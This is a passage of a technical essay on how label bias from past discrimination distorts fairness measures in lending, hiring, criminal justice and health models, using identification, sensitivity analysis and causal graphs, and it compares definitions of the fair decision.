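# Recovering fair decisions from records shaped by past discrimination, and testing how far the results depend on their assumptions

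## Why biased records do not reveal the fair decision by themselves

Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use predictive models to help make decisions about people, and they often fit those models to records of their own past decisions. If discrimination influenced some of those decisions, a model that reproduces them accurately also reproduces the discrimination, and a fairness check against the same records can miss it. Statisticians treat the recorded decision as an imperfect measurement of a fair decision that nobody wrote down. They ask how much the records can establish about the fair decision, and under which assumptions.

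A recent example is the student lender Earnest Operations, which settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million on 10 July 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, 2025). In its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that until 2018 Earnest's underwriters could in practice override the firm's models, that no written policy governed these exceptions, and that some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes. It also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, partly or wholly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. In its public announcement, the office described this as training models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing in settling.

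### Notation

Suppose a lender in a similar position wants to train a model on its old records. A *label* is the value a model learns to predict.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| A | protected attribute, the characteristic on which discrimination may have acted; A = 1 is the advantaged group | race |
| Y | recorded label | approved (1) or refused (0), as the file has it |
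| Y* | target label, the unrecorded decision or outcome one wants to predict | the decision the applicant should have received |
| V = (Z, X) | covariates: Z is an auxiliary variable, which predicts Y* but does not affect how Y departs from it; X is everything else | income, debts, payment history |
| D | selection, meaning whether an earlier decision allowed an outcome to enter the data | whether the applicant got a loan and could then repay or default |
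| R | a model's score | predicted chance of approval |
| Ŷ | predicted decision, equal to 1 when R passes a threshold | the model approves |

What Y* should be is itself in dispute. For now it is enough that it exists and that the file does not contain it.

Papers differ on whether Y = 1 is the favourable or the unfavourable outcome. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses Y = 1 for the advantaged outcome, such as admission to a college or not defaulting on a loan. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) studies criminal defendants and uses Y = 1 for those who reoffend. Under the first coding, discrimination in hiring turns a deserved 1 into a 0. Under the second, heavier policing of one group can turn a 0 into a 1 in rearrest data. A false positive is therefore an undeserved approval in lending, but a high-risk label on someone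 who would not have reoffended in criminal justice. Below, Y = 1 is favourable unless the text says otherwise.

### Two histories behind one approval rate

The lender's file shows that it approved 240 of 1,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group, a recorded rate of 24%. Assume for the moment that it never approved anyone in this group who did not deserve it, so that errors run one way only. Write α for the share of deserving applicants whom it refused. In symbols, α = P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, A = 0), the probability of a recorded refusal among people in group 0 whose target label is approval. Then

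P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = P(Y* = 1 | A = 0) × (1 − α).

Suppose a lender approved 240 of 1,000 applicants. Perhaps 300 deserved a loan and the lender turned away a fifth of them, so 60 of the 760 refusals were wrong. Or perhaps only 240 deserved a loan and all of them got one, so none of the refusals were wrong. Both histories can produce identical records.

Adjusting for covariates does not resolve the ambiguity, because the same equation holds within each set of applicants who share the same income, debts and payment history, and each set has its own target rate and α. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) show that there are more unknowns than equations. With two groups, a two-valued Z and X held fixed, there are four unknown target rates. The distortion mechanism, meaning the probabilities with which Y departs from Y*, adds eight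 more unknowns. The data supply four recorded approval rates, which give four equations for twelve unknowns. Any solution therefore needs assumptions that remove some of the unknowns.

A bigger file does not help either. With 1,000 applicants, the usual 95% confidence interval around the recorded rate runs from 21.4% to 26.6%. With a million, it shrinks to between 23.9% and 24.1%, but both histories still fit equally well. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with separating, in 1949, the errors that come from finite samples from the limits that remain when the distribution of the data is known exactly. More data reduce the sampling errors, but only better data can reduce the uncertainty that remains. For this lender, better data might be a batch of old applications that independent reviewers decide afresh,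 so that each has both the original label and the reviewers' label. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a method for writing assumptions about bias into a model, takes its distortion probabilities from such a doubly labelled subset or from domain knowledge.

### What the data and the assumptions pin down together

The data and the assumptions *identify* a quantity when they leave only one possible value for it, and *partially identify* it when they narrow it to a range. Depending on what we assume about the errors, the target approval rate in group 0 can be anywhere from completely unknown to known exactly.

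| Assumption about the records of group 0 | Target rates that fit a recorded 24% |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| No undeserved approvals | 24% to 100% |
| No undeserved approvals, and at most a fifth of the deserving refused | 24% to 30% |
| No undeserved approvals, and exactly a fifth of the deserving refused | 30% |
| No errors at all | 24% |

The first row is correct, though it may look extreme, because if the lender could err in both directions without limit, perhaps nobody deserved a loan and all 240 approvals were mistakes. An analyst who trains on Y as though it were Y* makes the assumption in the last row, usually without writing it down. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions, a pattern Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

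A *sensitivity analysis* recomputes a result at different values of a *sensitivity parameter*, a number that measures how strongly an assumption fails. Here the parameter can be α, with α = 0 meaning that the records are right. Suppose the lender approved 36% of the advantaged group, those records are correct, and an analyst concludes that a smaller share of the disadvantaged group deserved loans. The target rate in group 0 is 0.24/(1 − α), which stays below 0.36 as long as α is less than one third. One third is therefore the *breakdown value*, the smallest value of the parameter at which the conclusion no longer holds. An analyst who finds it believable that the lender refused one deserving applicant in three should drop the conclusion, while one who can rule out anything above one in ten may keep it.

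The error rate at which the conclusion fails depends on how errors are counted. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) uses P(Y ≠ Y*), the share of all records that are wrong. By that measure, applied to group 0 alone, the same conclusion fails at 12%, since 120 wrongful refusals would raise the target rate from 24% to 36%. Those 120 refusals are also a third of the group's deserving applicants, which sounds much worse than 12% of its records.

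Often more than one assumption is in doubt. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) extends the breakdown point, a single number introduced by Joel Horowitz and Manski in 1995, to a curve called the *breakdown frontier*. The curve marks the weakest combinations of assumptions that still support a conclusion. Suppose the lender also favoured the advantaged group and approved 10% of its undeserving applicants. A recorded rate of 36% in that group then implies a target rate of (0.36 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 29%, and the breakdown value of α falls from 33% to about 17%. If the lender approved 16% of that group's undeserving applicants, the conclusion fails even with no discrimination against group 0.

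### Reading a causal graph

Assumptions about who influences what are easier to inspect in a drawing. A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may directly influence another. For the lender it could be

V → Y* → Y ← A.

Income and payment history influence the decision an applicant should receive (Y*). That decision and race (A) both influence the recorded decision. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) stresses that drawing an arrow assumes little, because it only allows for an influence that may turn out to be zero. The main assumptions are in the missing arrows, which rule out direct influences. The important one in this graph is the missing arrow from A to Y*, which assumes that race does not directly influence the decision an applicant should receive.

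A dashed two-headed arrow marks an unrecorded cause that two variables share. In a study of how those variables are related, this cause is an *unmeasured confounder*. For example, parental wealth may influence both the college an applicant attended and the applicant's ability to repay. If the file omits parental wealth, some of its effect would be mistaken for an effect of the college when repayment is compared between colleges.

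The missing arrow from A to Y* can also be written as a *conditional independence* statement, Y* ⊥ A | V, read "Y* is independent of A given V". It means that among applicants with the same V, the same share of each group should be approved. The overall share that should be approved may still differ between groups if they differ in income or debts. The lender can use its file to check the corresponding statement about the recorded label, Y ⊥ A | V, but not the statement about Y*.

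Graphs matter because different mechanisms can produce the same disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the admission rate for men was 14 percentage points higher than for women. In their simplified model, the humanities admit 10% of applicants and the sciences 80%, whatever the applicant's sex. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to the sciences, so the university admits 45% of women and 59% of men. The 14-point gap comes entirely from where people apply. The gap would also be 14 points if both sexes applied to the same departments in equal proportions and each department's admission rate were 14 points higher for men. Someone who sees only sex and admission could not tell the two mechanisms apart, however many applicants there were, but could do so if the records included department. The lender's problem is harder because the variable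 missing from its records is Y*. Similarly, Hardt and colleagues proved that a fairness test using only predictions, labels and group membership cannot distinguish between certain dependency structures that call for different judgements about fairness.

### The standard fairness measures and the label they rely on

Suppose the lender has trained its model and now tests it on 1,000 applicants from each group. The first two columns of counts use the recorded label. The last column uses the target label under the first history, in which 60 of the refused applicants in group 0 deserved a loan. Suppose also that the model approves 6 of those 60, the same one-in-ten rate as for recorded refusals in general.

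| Label and model's decision | A = 1, recorded | A = 0, recorded | A = 0, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, model approves | 270 | 180 | 186 |
| Label 1, model refuses | 90 | 60 | 114 |
| Label 0, model approves | 64 | 76 | 70 |
| Label 0, model refuses | 576 | 684 | 630 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | A = 1, recorded | A = 0, recorded | A = 0, target |
|---|---|---|---|
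| Approval rate: approved, out of everyone | 33.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| True positive rate: approved, out of those with label 1 | 75% | 75% | 62% |
| False negative rate: refused, out of those with label 1 | 25% | 25% | 38% |
| False positive rate: approved, out of those with label 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value: label 1, out of those approved | 80.8% | 70.3% | 72.7% |

*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates in the two groups (Ŷ ⊥ A), and this model fails it. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates, and *equalised odds* requires equal false positive rates as well (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y). The model satisfies both exactly on the recorded labels, but on the target labels it approves 62% of deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and 75% in the other. The 62% depends on the guess about how many of the 60 wrongly refused people the model approves. If it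 approves none of them, the figure is 60%, and if it approves all of them, the figure is 80%, which is higher than the other group's 75%.

*Calibration* here requires that people with the same score have the same chance of label 1 in both groups, or Y ⊥ A | R. Many authors also want the score to equal that chance. Suppose the lender approved 40% of the applicants in group 0 with a score of 0.40. If it refused a fifth of the deserving applicants among them and approved no undeserving ones, half of them deserved approval, so the score is ten percentage points too low even though it matches the recorded approval rate exactly. In experiments reported in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the predictor stayed calibrated to the biased label but drifted steadily away from the true one as label bias grew.

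These measures also constrain one another. Chouldechova derives an identity in which p is the share of a group with label 1, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups differ in p, an imperfect classifier with equal predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. In data from Broward County, Florida, where label 1 is adverse, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended by the recorded measure. The risk score COMPAS had false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. The conflict follows mathematically from the difference in p, but p is itself a recorded rate. If the lender had refused a third of the deserving applicants in group 0, both groups would have a target rate of 36%, and measuring against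 Y* would remove this conflict.

Every measure here except demographic parity compares predictions with a label, so wrong labels distort it. Demographic parity can be measured without labels, but a model trained on wrong labels can still approve the wrong people, and equal approval rates would not reveal that. Fawkes and colleagues tested fairness measures on 14 benchmark datasets in 2024 and found that demographic parity was the most robust to biased data and that measures based on predictive value were the most fragile. Later work has examined label errors in both training and test data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that flipping training labels against the disadvantaged group hurt fairness considerably more than leaving that group out of the data, with a marked effect on the group's true positive rate. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*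 (2026) compared test results under corrupted and clean labels, in a task where models outline regions of a picture. When corruption rose from 50% to 75% on a set of face images, the accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured with the corrupted labels but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured with the clean ones.

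## What counts as the fair decision

A lender has to decide what a correct record would contain before it can correct its old records. The literature has three main candidates for Y*, which can differ for the same applicant.

| Target | What Y* = 1 means for a loan applicant | What the analyst has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Desert decision | The applicant deserves the loan | Which actions, efforts or abilities earn a loan |
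| Unobserved outcome | The applicant would repay | That repayment is the right basis for lending |
| Path-based decision | The lender would have approved the applicant if race had not acted along disallowed paths | A causal graph, and the choice of paths to disallow |

### What the applicant deserves

Zhang and colleagues define Y* as the *desert decision*, the decision a person rightfully deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. They draw on the philosophers Joel Feinberg, Wojciech Sadurski and David Miller. The usual analysis of desert has three parts: a person, what they deserve, and the feature that makes them deserve it, called the *desert base*. Napoletano (2022), in *Desert Is a Dyadic Relation*, disputes this analysis but accepts that it is the orthodox one. Feinberg's examples, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, include a student who deserves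 a high grade for a good paper and an official who deserves promotion for diligence. Miller held that a feature can be a desert base only if we could also hold an attitude such as admiration or disapproval toward someone because of it. Sadurski and others hold that people must be responsible for the feature, and must already have it when they begin to deserve something because of it.

Sadurski's conditions fit a payment history better than a forecast. Missed payments have already happened, but a default that a model predicts has not, so it cannot make an applicant deserve a refusal today. Both conditions have critics. For example, diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food seem to deserve compensation, though they are not responsible for their illness.

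Zhang and colleagues' loan example is more modest than their definition. A bank applies a fixed rule g to income, debts and past overdue payments, with some independent noise ε*, and Y* = 1 when g(V, ε*) is above zero. Philosophers would call this *entitlement*, which is what an institution's rules give a person, whereas someone can deserve a thing that no rule provides. The difference matters when the rule is bad. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who moved house in the past year, whatever their race. A method that checks only for unequal treatment of the groups will count those refusals as part of Y*, though few people would say the movers deserved them.

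### What would actually happen

The second candidate is a fact about the world, such as whether an applicant would repay, whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a patient is ill. Using such a fact avoids the argument about merit, and the outcome sometimes becomes known later. For future events, however, one person's outcome is weak evidence of how good a score is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, 70% of people with a certain score reoffend. The score may be accurate even though the other 30% do not.

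Turning a predicted outcome into a decision also requires somebody to choose what risk of default justifies a refusal, and that choice depends on the consequences. For example, wrongly flagging a prisoner as high-risk does harm if the flag leads to detention, but may do good if it leads to extra services. Using the outcome as the target also allows for real differences between groups with the same V. If employers lay off members of group 0 first, two applicants from different groups with identical files can have different chances of default, and an accurate forecast that uses race will rate them differently.

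### What would have happened without certain influences

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along causal paths that the analyst disallows. In one of their examples, gender may affect a construction agency's hiring decision both directly and through the applicant's number of children and performance on a test of physical strength. They allow only the path through strength, because the work requires it. They would not consider a strength test appropriate for an accounting job. They then search for the probability distribution that is closest to the data while keeping the disallowed effect at zero, or small enough to tolerate. They make predictions from this "fair world" instead of from the recorded one.

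The fair decision can change greatly depending on which causal paths the analyst allows. In the simplified Berkeley model of Plečko and Bareinboim, sex affects admission only through the department people apply to. The fair admission rate for women is 45% if the analyst allows that path and 59%, the rate for men, if not. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call department a *resolving variable* if the analyst allows the path through it. Plečko and Bareinboim connect such choices to the legal idea of business necessity, under which an employer may be able to use a job-relevant criterion even if it disadvantages one group.

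*Counterfactual fairness*, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies a similar idea to a single person. The prediction must have the same distribution as it would if that person had belonged to the other group and everything about them that depends on group membership had changed accordingly. This requires modeling each individual's counterfactuals, which Kilbertus and colleagues call delicate, since even the effect of race on a whole group is hard to determine.

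Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not remove its direct effect. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) imagine reviewers who value degrees in maths and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and women 80% of the statisticians. A model trained to predict the reviewers' scores from the degree alone gives maths 5.6 and statistics 4.4. The model penalises statistics because the reviewers penalised women, and an auditor who considers degree a legitimate criterion could easily miss this.

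### The same file and a different race

The basic requirement for the desert decision is Y* ⊥ A | V, which means that among people with the same V, the same share of each group deserves approval. Zhang and colleagues support this requirement with *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. The court wrote that the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

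Nabi and Shpitser quote the same sentence in support of their definition. Y(1, V(0)) is the decision an applicant from group 0 would have received if A had been 1 and V had kept its actual value. The *natural direct effect* of A is the average difference between this decision and the one the applicant did receive. Like the court's question, this effect concerns Y, the employer's action. The condition of Zhang and colleagues concerns Y*, a decision that perhaps no employer ever made, so the legal analogy for their condition is suggestive but inexact.

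The condition is also far too weak to define desert. Zhang and colleagues point out that a lender who tosses a coin for every applicant satisfies it, because that lender approves half of each group at every level of V. A lender who approves only the applicants with the largest debts satisfies it too. Their identification theorem also requires an auxiliary variable that predicts Y*, and this requirement rules out the coin toss but not the preference for large debts.

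Whether the condition is necessary depends on what the file contains. Ashurst and colleagues describe a music course in which half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. In both sexes, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of the others pass the final exam, so the exam result is a fair label. The file records only the result of an entry test, which all high-aptitude men pass but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. In both sexes, 5% of low-aptitude students pass it. Among students who failed the entry test, about 14% of the women and 5% of the men go on to pass the final exam. The label is therefore independent of sex overall and given aptitude, but not given the entry test, so an analyst would be wrong to assume Y* ⊥ A | V here.

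### Whether the trade-off disappears

Zhang and colleagues claim that predicting Y* avoids the usual conflict between accuracy and fairness. Their argument starts from τ(V) = P(Y* = 1 | V), the share of people with a given V who deserve approval. Under the condition, this share is the same in both groups, so adding A to a model that already uses V does not improve its predictions of Y*. The most accurate prediction of Y* therefore does not use race, and it is also calibrated.

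The argument is valid, but it covers only the kinds of fairness that follow from the condition itself. Suppose V includes only payment history, and in both groups 80% of applicants with a good history deserve a loan, compared with 20% of those with a poor history. The lender approves everyone with a good history, which is the most accurate yes-or-no rule.

| Per 1,000 applicants | A = 1 | A = 0 |
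|---|---|---|
| Good payment history, approved | 700 | 400 |
| Poor payment history, refused | 300 | 600 |
| Deserve a loan | 620 | 440 |
| Deserve a loan and get one | 560 | 320 |
| Share of deserving applicants approved | 90% | 73% |
| Share of approved applicants who deserve it | 80% | 80% |

The rule never uses race and decides correctly for 80% of applicants in each group, yet it violates equal opportunity, even when measured against Y*. The lender could raise the 73% to 90% by also approving about 65% of the group 0 applicants with poor histories, chosen at random, but its accuracy in that group would then fall from 80% to 57%. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid this conflict, but it remains whenever the groups differ in V and someone wants equal error rates.

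A second trade-off is between predicting Y* and predicting Y. In a simulation of 4,000 records that satisfied all their assumptions, Zhang and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Their method scored 0.820 at predicting Y* and 0.606 at predicting Y, while a standard model trained on Y scored 0.603 at predicting Y* and 0.772 at predicting Y. A lender who judges models by their agreement with old decisions would therefore choose the model that is worse at finding deserving applicants. In 2018, Nabi and Shpitser limited the direct effect of race in a model of reoffending and saw accuracy fall from 67.8% to 66.4%. They measured accuracy against recorded reoffending, so if policing had distorted those records, some of the lost accuracy may have been agreement with errors.

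### How a fair label can yield an unfair prediction

In the lender's table, 62% of group 1 and 44% of group 0 deserve a loan, a gap of 18 percentage points. The lender approves 70% and 40%, a gap of 30 points. Ashurst and colleagues call such a widening *introduced total variation*, defined as

|E(Ŷ | A = 1) − E(Ŷ | A = 0)| − |E(Y* | A = 1) − E(Y* | A = 0)|,

where the label that the model learns is assumed here to be Y*. In this case it is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12.

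Their own example is more extreme. In a hiring test, 51% of maths graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass. Among applicants, 80% of men studied maths and 80% of women studied statistics, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 points. A yes-or-no model that weighs all errors equally predicts that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail, so the predicted pass rates of men and women differ by 60 points. The label satisfies the condition of Zhang and colleagues, because men and women with the same degree pass at the same rate.

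Ashurst and colleagues give a graphical condition for when this can happen. The model must have a feature connected to A by an open path in the causal graph, meaning a path along which statistical dependence can pass. The same feature must also help predict the label once the model has its other features. For every graph that meets both requirements, some set of probabilities makes every optimal predictor widen the gap. Payment history meets both in the lending example, as would most useful features in most files. The theorem shows only that widening is possible, so they also generated 1,000 random models that met the condition. With yes-or-no predictions, the gap widened by more than 0.01 in 20% of them.

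Predicting probabilities can help avoid widening the gap between the groups. With squared error or cross-entropy, two common training losses, the best prediction is the expected label given the features. An optimal model can then widen the gap only if A is not among its features and would add information about the label beyond them. When Y* ⊥ A | V holds and the model uses all of V, A adds nothing, so τ(V) averages exactly 62% in one group and 44% in the other. The widening comes from turning τ(V) into a yes or no, which Zhang and colleagues also do when they apply their method to real data. A lender could instead approve each applicant with probability τ(V), which would restore the 18-point gap but reduce accuracy from 80% to 68%.

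In the music course, A does add information, and giving the model each student's sex removes the introduced gap. The expected result rises from about 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the entry test and falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, for women who passed. Some women who passed may reasonably object, although women as a group gain.

### Past injustice in the covariates

So far the lender has taken payment histories at face value. Suppose that group 0 has more poor histories because banks once refused its members ordinary credit and left them with expensive loans. The condition Y* ⊥ A | V can still hold, and the target rates are still 62% and 44%. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, argue that procedures that ignore group membership reproduce inequalities of this kind. They use an example from the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, in which a bank lends only to wealthy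 people. The bank's decisions are highly accurate, since wealth makes repayment easier, but people from poorer families never get a loan to invest. Measuring repayment better would not answer this objection, so the objection also applies to using the unobserved outcome as a target.

Philosophers disagree about exactly what the wrong is. Deborah Hellman holds that a decision can wrong people by compounding an injustice they have already suffered. An essay presented at the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020) expresses doubt about this view and gives more weight to how decisions may sustain patterns that undermine equality of status and opportunity in the future.

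An analyst with a path-based target can respond by disallowing the path from race through payment history. If that path accounts for the whole difference between the groups, the target for group 0 rises from 44% to 62%. Someone who prefers desert can use Sadurski's responsibility condition to argue that the part of a bad record produced by discrimination cannot make people deserve a refusal, because they are not responsible for it. I think either response is defensible only as a moral judgement about V, made before estimation begins.

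### Objections about evidence and causation

Zhang and colleagues expect some readers to find the desert decision metaphysical or unverifiable. They reply that the concept deepens our understanding of fairness and leads to useful statistical methods. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't help resolve disagreements about what someone deserves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names effort and performance as common desert bases, and they can conflict, as when an employee works hard but produces little. Fresh decisions by independent reviewers would show what the reviewers value, which may not be what the employee deserves.

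The path-based target has a similar weakness. Kilbertus and colleagues built on a proof by Hardt and colleagues to show that the data alone are not generally enough to tell whether the protected attribute influences the best predictor through a path the analyst would disallow. Repayment and reoffending are easier to check, but only where someone eventually observes them.

Scholars also dispute whether race can be a cause in the sense that these graphs require. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories are partly made up of the features that analysts treat as their effects. If steering men towards maths is part of what makes sex the social category it is, then a model that uses a maths degree is already using sex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness, if lower income is part of what it means to be Black in a given society, then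 comparing Black and White applicants with equal incomes may not isolate race. Naftali Weinberger replies that causal analysis can work with the signals of race instead. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly propose intervening on proxies such as names, which an experimenter can change on a résumé. This makes the causal question clearer but narrower, because changing a name does not change the schooling or wealth that may have come with a person's race.

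The objection applies most directly to path-based targets, because they need a well-defined effect of race. An analyst can state Y* ⊥ A | V in purely statistical terms, but still has to decide which features belong in V and which are part of A.

### Deliberate support for a disadvantaged group

Some people reject the condition itself because they think a fair decision should sometimes favour a disadvantaged group. Zhang and colleagues mention the World Trade Organization's special provisions for developing countries and John Rawls's principle that social arrangements should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Schwöbel and Remmers argue for intervening against existing inequality. They want decision-makers to state their long-term goal and model the effects of pursuing it, and they give the example of European efforts to put more women on company boards.

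Zhang and colleagues accommodate such policies by letting Y* depend on A to a degree that the decision-maker fixes in advance. For example, the lender might decide that past exclusion justifies approving 30% of group 0 applicants with poor payment histories instead of 20%. The target rate for the group would then rise from 44% to 50%, so a lender that had approved 44% would have approved too few. An employer with a similar policy would have difficulty with the question in *Carson*, because it would have treated some applicants differently had they been of another race. The records cannot show whether 30% is right, because the figure reflects how much support the lender thinks it owes.

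## How past discrimination changes what is recorded

After choosing a target, the lender still has to work out how its records came to differ from that target. Discrimination may have affected the decision, how an outcome was measured, whose outcomes were recorded, or what happened to people afterwards. Fawkes and colleagues found more than one of these problems in most of the benchmark datasets they examined. The problems need different corrections, and the wrong correction can make predictions worse.

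### When the biased decision is the label

When Y is an underwriter's decision, the graph is still the lender's earlier one, V → Y* → Y ← A, with discrimination as the arrow from A to Y. Let α_a be the share of deserving applicants in group a whom the lender refuses, and β_a the share of undeserving applicants whom it approves. Among applicants with the same V,

P(Y = 1 | A = a, V) = (1 − α_a) × P(Y* = 1 | A = a, V) + β_a × P(Y* = 0 | A = a, V).

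The first term counts deserved approvals and the second counts undeserved ones. Discrimination makes α or β differ between the groups. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, used a similar model, in which the labels come from an agent who may be biased but otherwise tries to be accurate. They assumed that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. Zhang and colleagues (2026) replied that it is unclear whether this assumption identifies the distribution of Y*.

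An experiment can clearly show discrimination and still leave much unknown. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements with fictitious résumés, each randomly assigned a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. In their 2004 results, employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were random, both sets of résumés should have deserved callbacks equally often, so the gap reflects how employers treated the names.

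The experiment does not show which decisions were wrong. Employers may have called only deserving applicants, with a deserved rate of 9.65%. In that case, they passed over a third of the deserving applicants with Black-sounding names (1 − 6.45/9.65), and correcting the records would mean adding callbacks for those names. Or employers may have called every deserving applicant, with a deserved rate of 6.45%. In that case, they also called 3.4% of the undeserving applicants with White-sounding names, and correcting the records would mean removing callbacks for those names. The callbacks alone therefore do not determine the target rate P(Y* = 1 | V) or the two error rates.

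### When a proxy measures the outcome unevenly

Courts want to know who will reoffend, but their records show whom the police arrested again. Health systems want to know who needs care, but their records show what the care cost. Such a stand-in is a *proxy*. The graph looks the same, but the arrow from A to Y now stands for things like heavier policing of a neighbourhood or difficulty in seeing a doctor. The earlier equation covers any yes-or-no proxy. For a proxy in dollars, a simple version is

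E(Y | Y*, A) = k + cY* − δ(1 − A),

where Y* is the number of a patient's chronic conditions, k is a baseline cost, c is the cost of one more condition, and δ is the shortfall in spending on group 0 at equal illness.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical spending in the following year and did not use race. The researchers compared its scores with the later health and spending of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

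| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly spending | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Average number of active chronic conditions | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Spending at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of the score | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Average spending was higher for Black patients than for white patients, so underspending on Black patients isn't visible in the overall figures. Among patients with the same number of conditions, however, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower. The gap was $1,144 after adjusting for the specific illnesses patients had.

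The score was close to calibrated for spending, and this is why it was miscalibrated for illness. If Black and White patients with the same score have the same expected spending, averaging the equation over those patients gives

E(Y* | R, A = 0) − E(Y* | R, A = 1) = δ/c,

assuming that c and δ are the same at every score. For example, if one more condition costs $1,800 and the shortfall is also $1,800, Black patients have one more condition than White patients with the same score. A more accurate prediction of spending would not close this gap. What the records have lost is E(Y* | R, A), the average need of each group at a given score.

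The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and 17.7% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual later health, which is not available when a model makes its predictions, so it overstates how much a better label alone could raise that share. When the researchers trained their own models, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black if the model predicted spending and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, close to the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

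*A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2023) generalises this point. Harm can arise when the relation between the proxy and the true label differs between groups, and even the best possible model of the proxy can then be unfair by the true label. In the graph above, this difference comes from the arrow that runs from A to Y without passing through Y*. The paper's experiments on synthetic health insurance data confirmed that evaluating a model against the proxy hides this unfairness. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (2025) proved that enforcing fairness on biased labels necessarily leaves scores miscalibrated between groups on the true labels. Its proposed training penalty reduced the calibration gap by up to 7.2% across eight datasets, so it is not a substitute for better labels.

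A proxy's errors can also depend on earlier decisions. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the health-spending case, treating high spending as a yes-or-no sign of high need. In the whole population, 37% of patients without high need had high spending, and 38% of patients with high need did not. Among patients already in the programme, the figures were 64% and 13%. Closer supervision may have raised their spending beyond what their illness explained. Enrolled patients made up just 1.3% of the original observations, so they barely affect the overall error rates, but those rates are far off for enrolled patients.

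A feature can also predict arrest for reasons unrelated to offending. Police arrest more people where they patrol more, so a defendant's neighbourhood helps predict rearrest even if it does little to predict offending. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding such a feature can make predictions of reoffending less accurate. This happens when, with the other features held fixed, the feature is related to arrest and offending in opposite directions.

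### When only some people have a label

A lender that wants to predict repayment can read the outcome from its books, but only for people to whom it lent. The graph has arrows from V to Y* and from both V and A to the lending decision D. The file contains Y = Y* where D = 1 and a blank where D = 0. Every recorded label can be correct, but the repayment rate for all applicants is

P(Y* = 1 | A, V) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, A, V) × P(D = 1 | A, V) + P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, A, V) × P(D = 0 | A, V).

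The lost quantity is P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, A, V), the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

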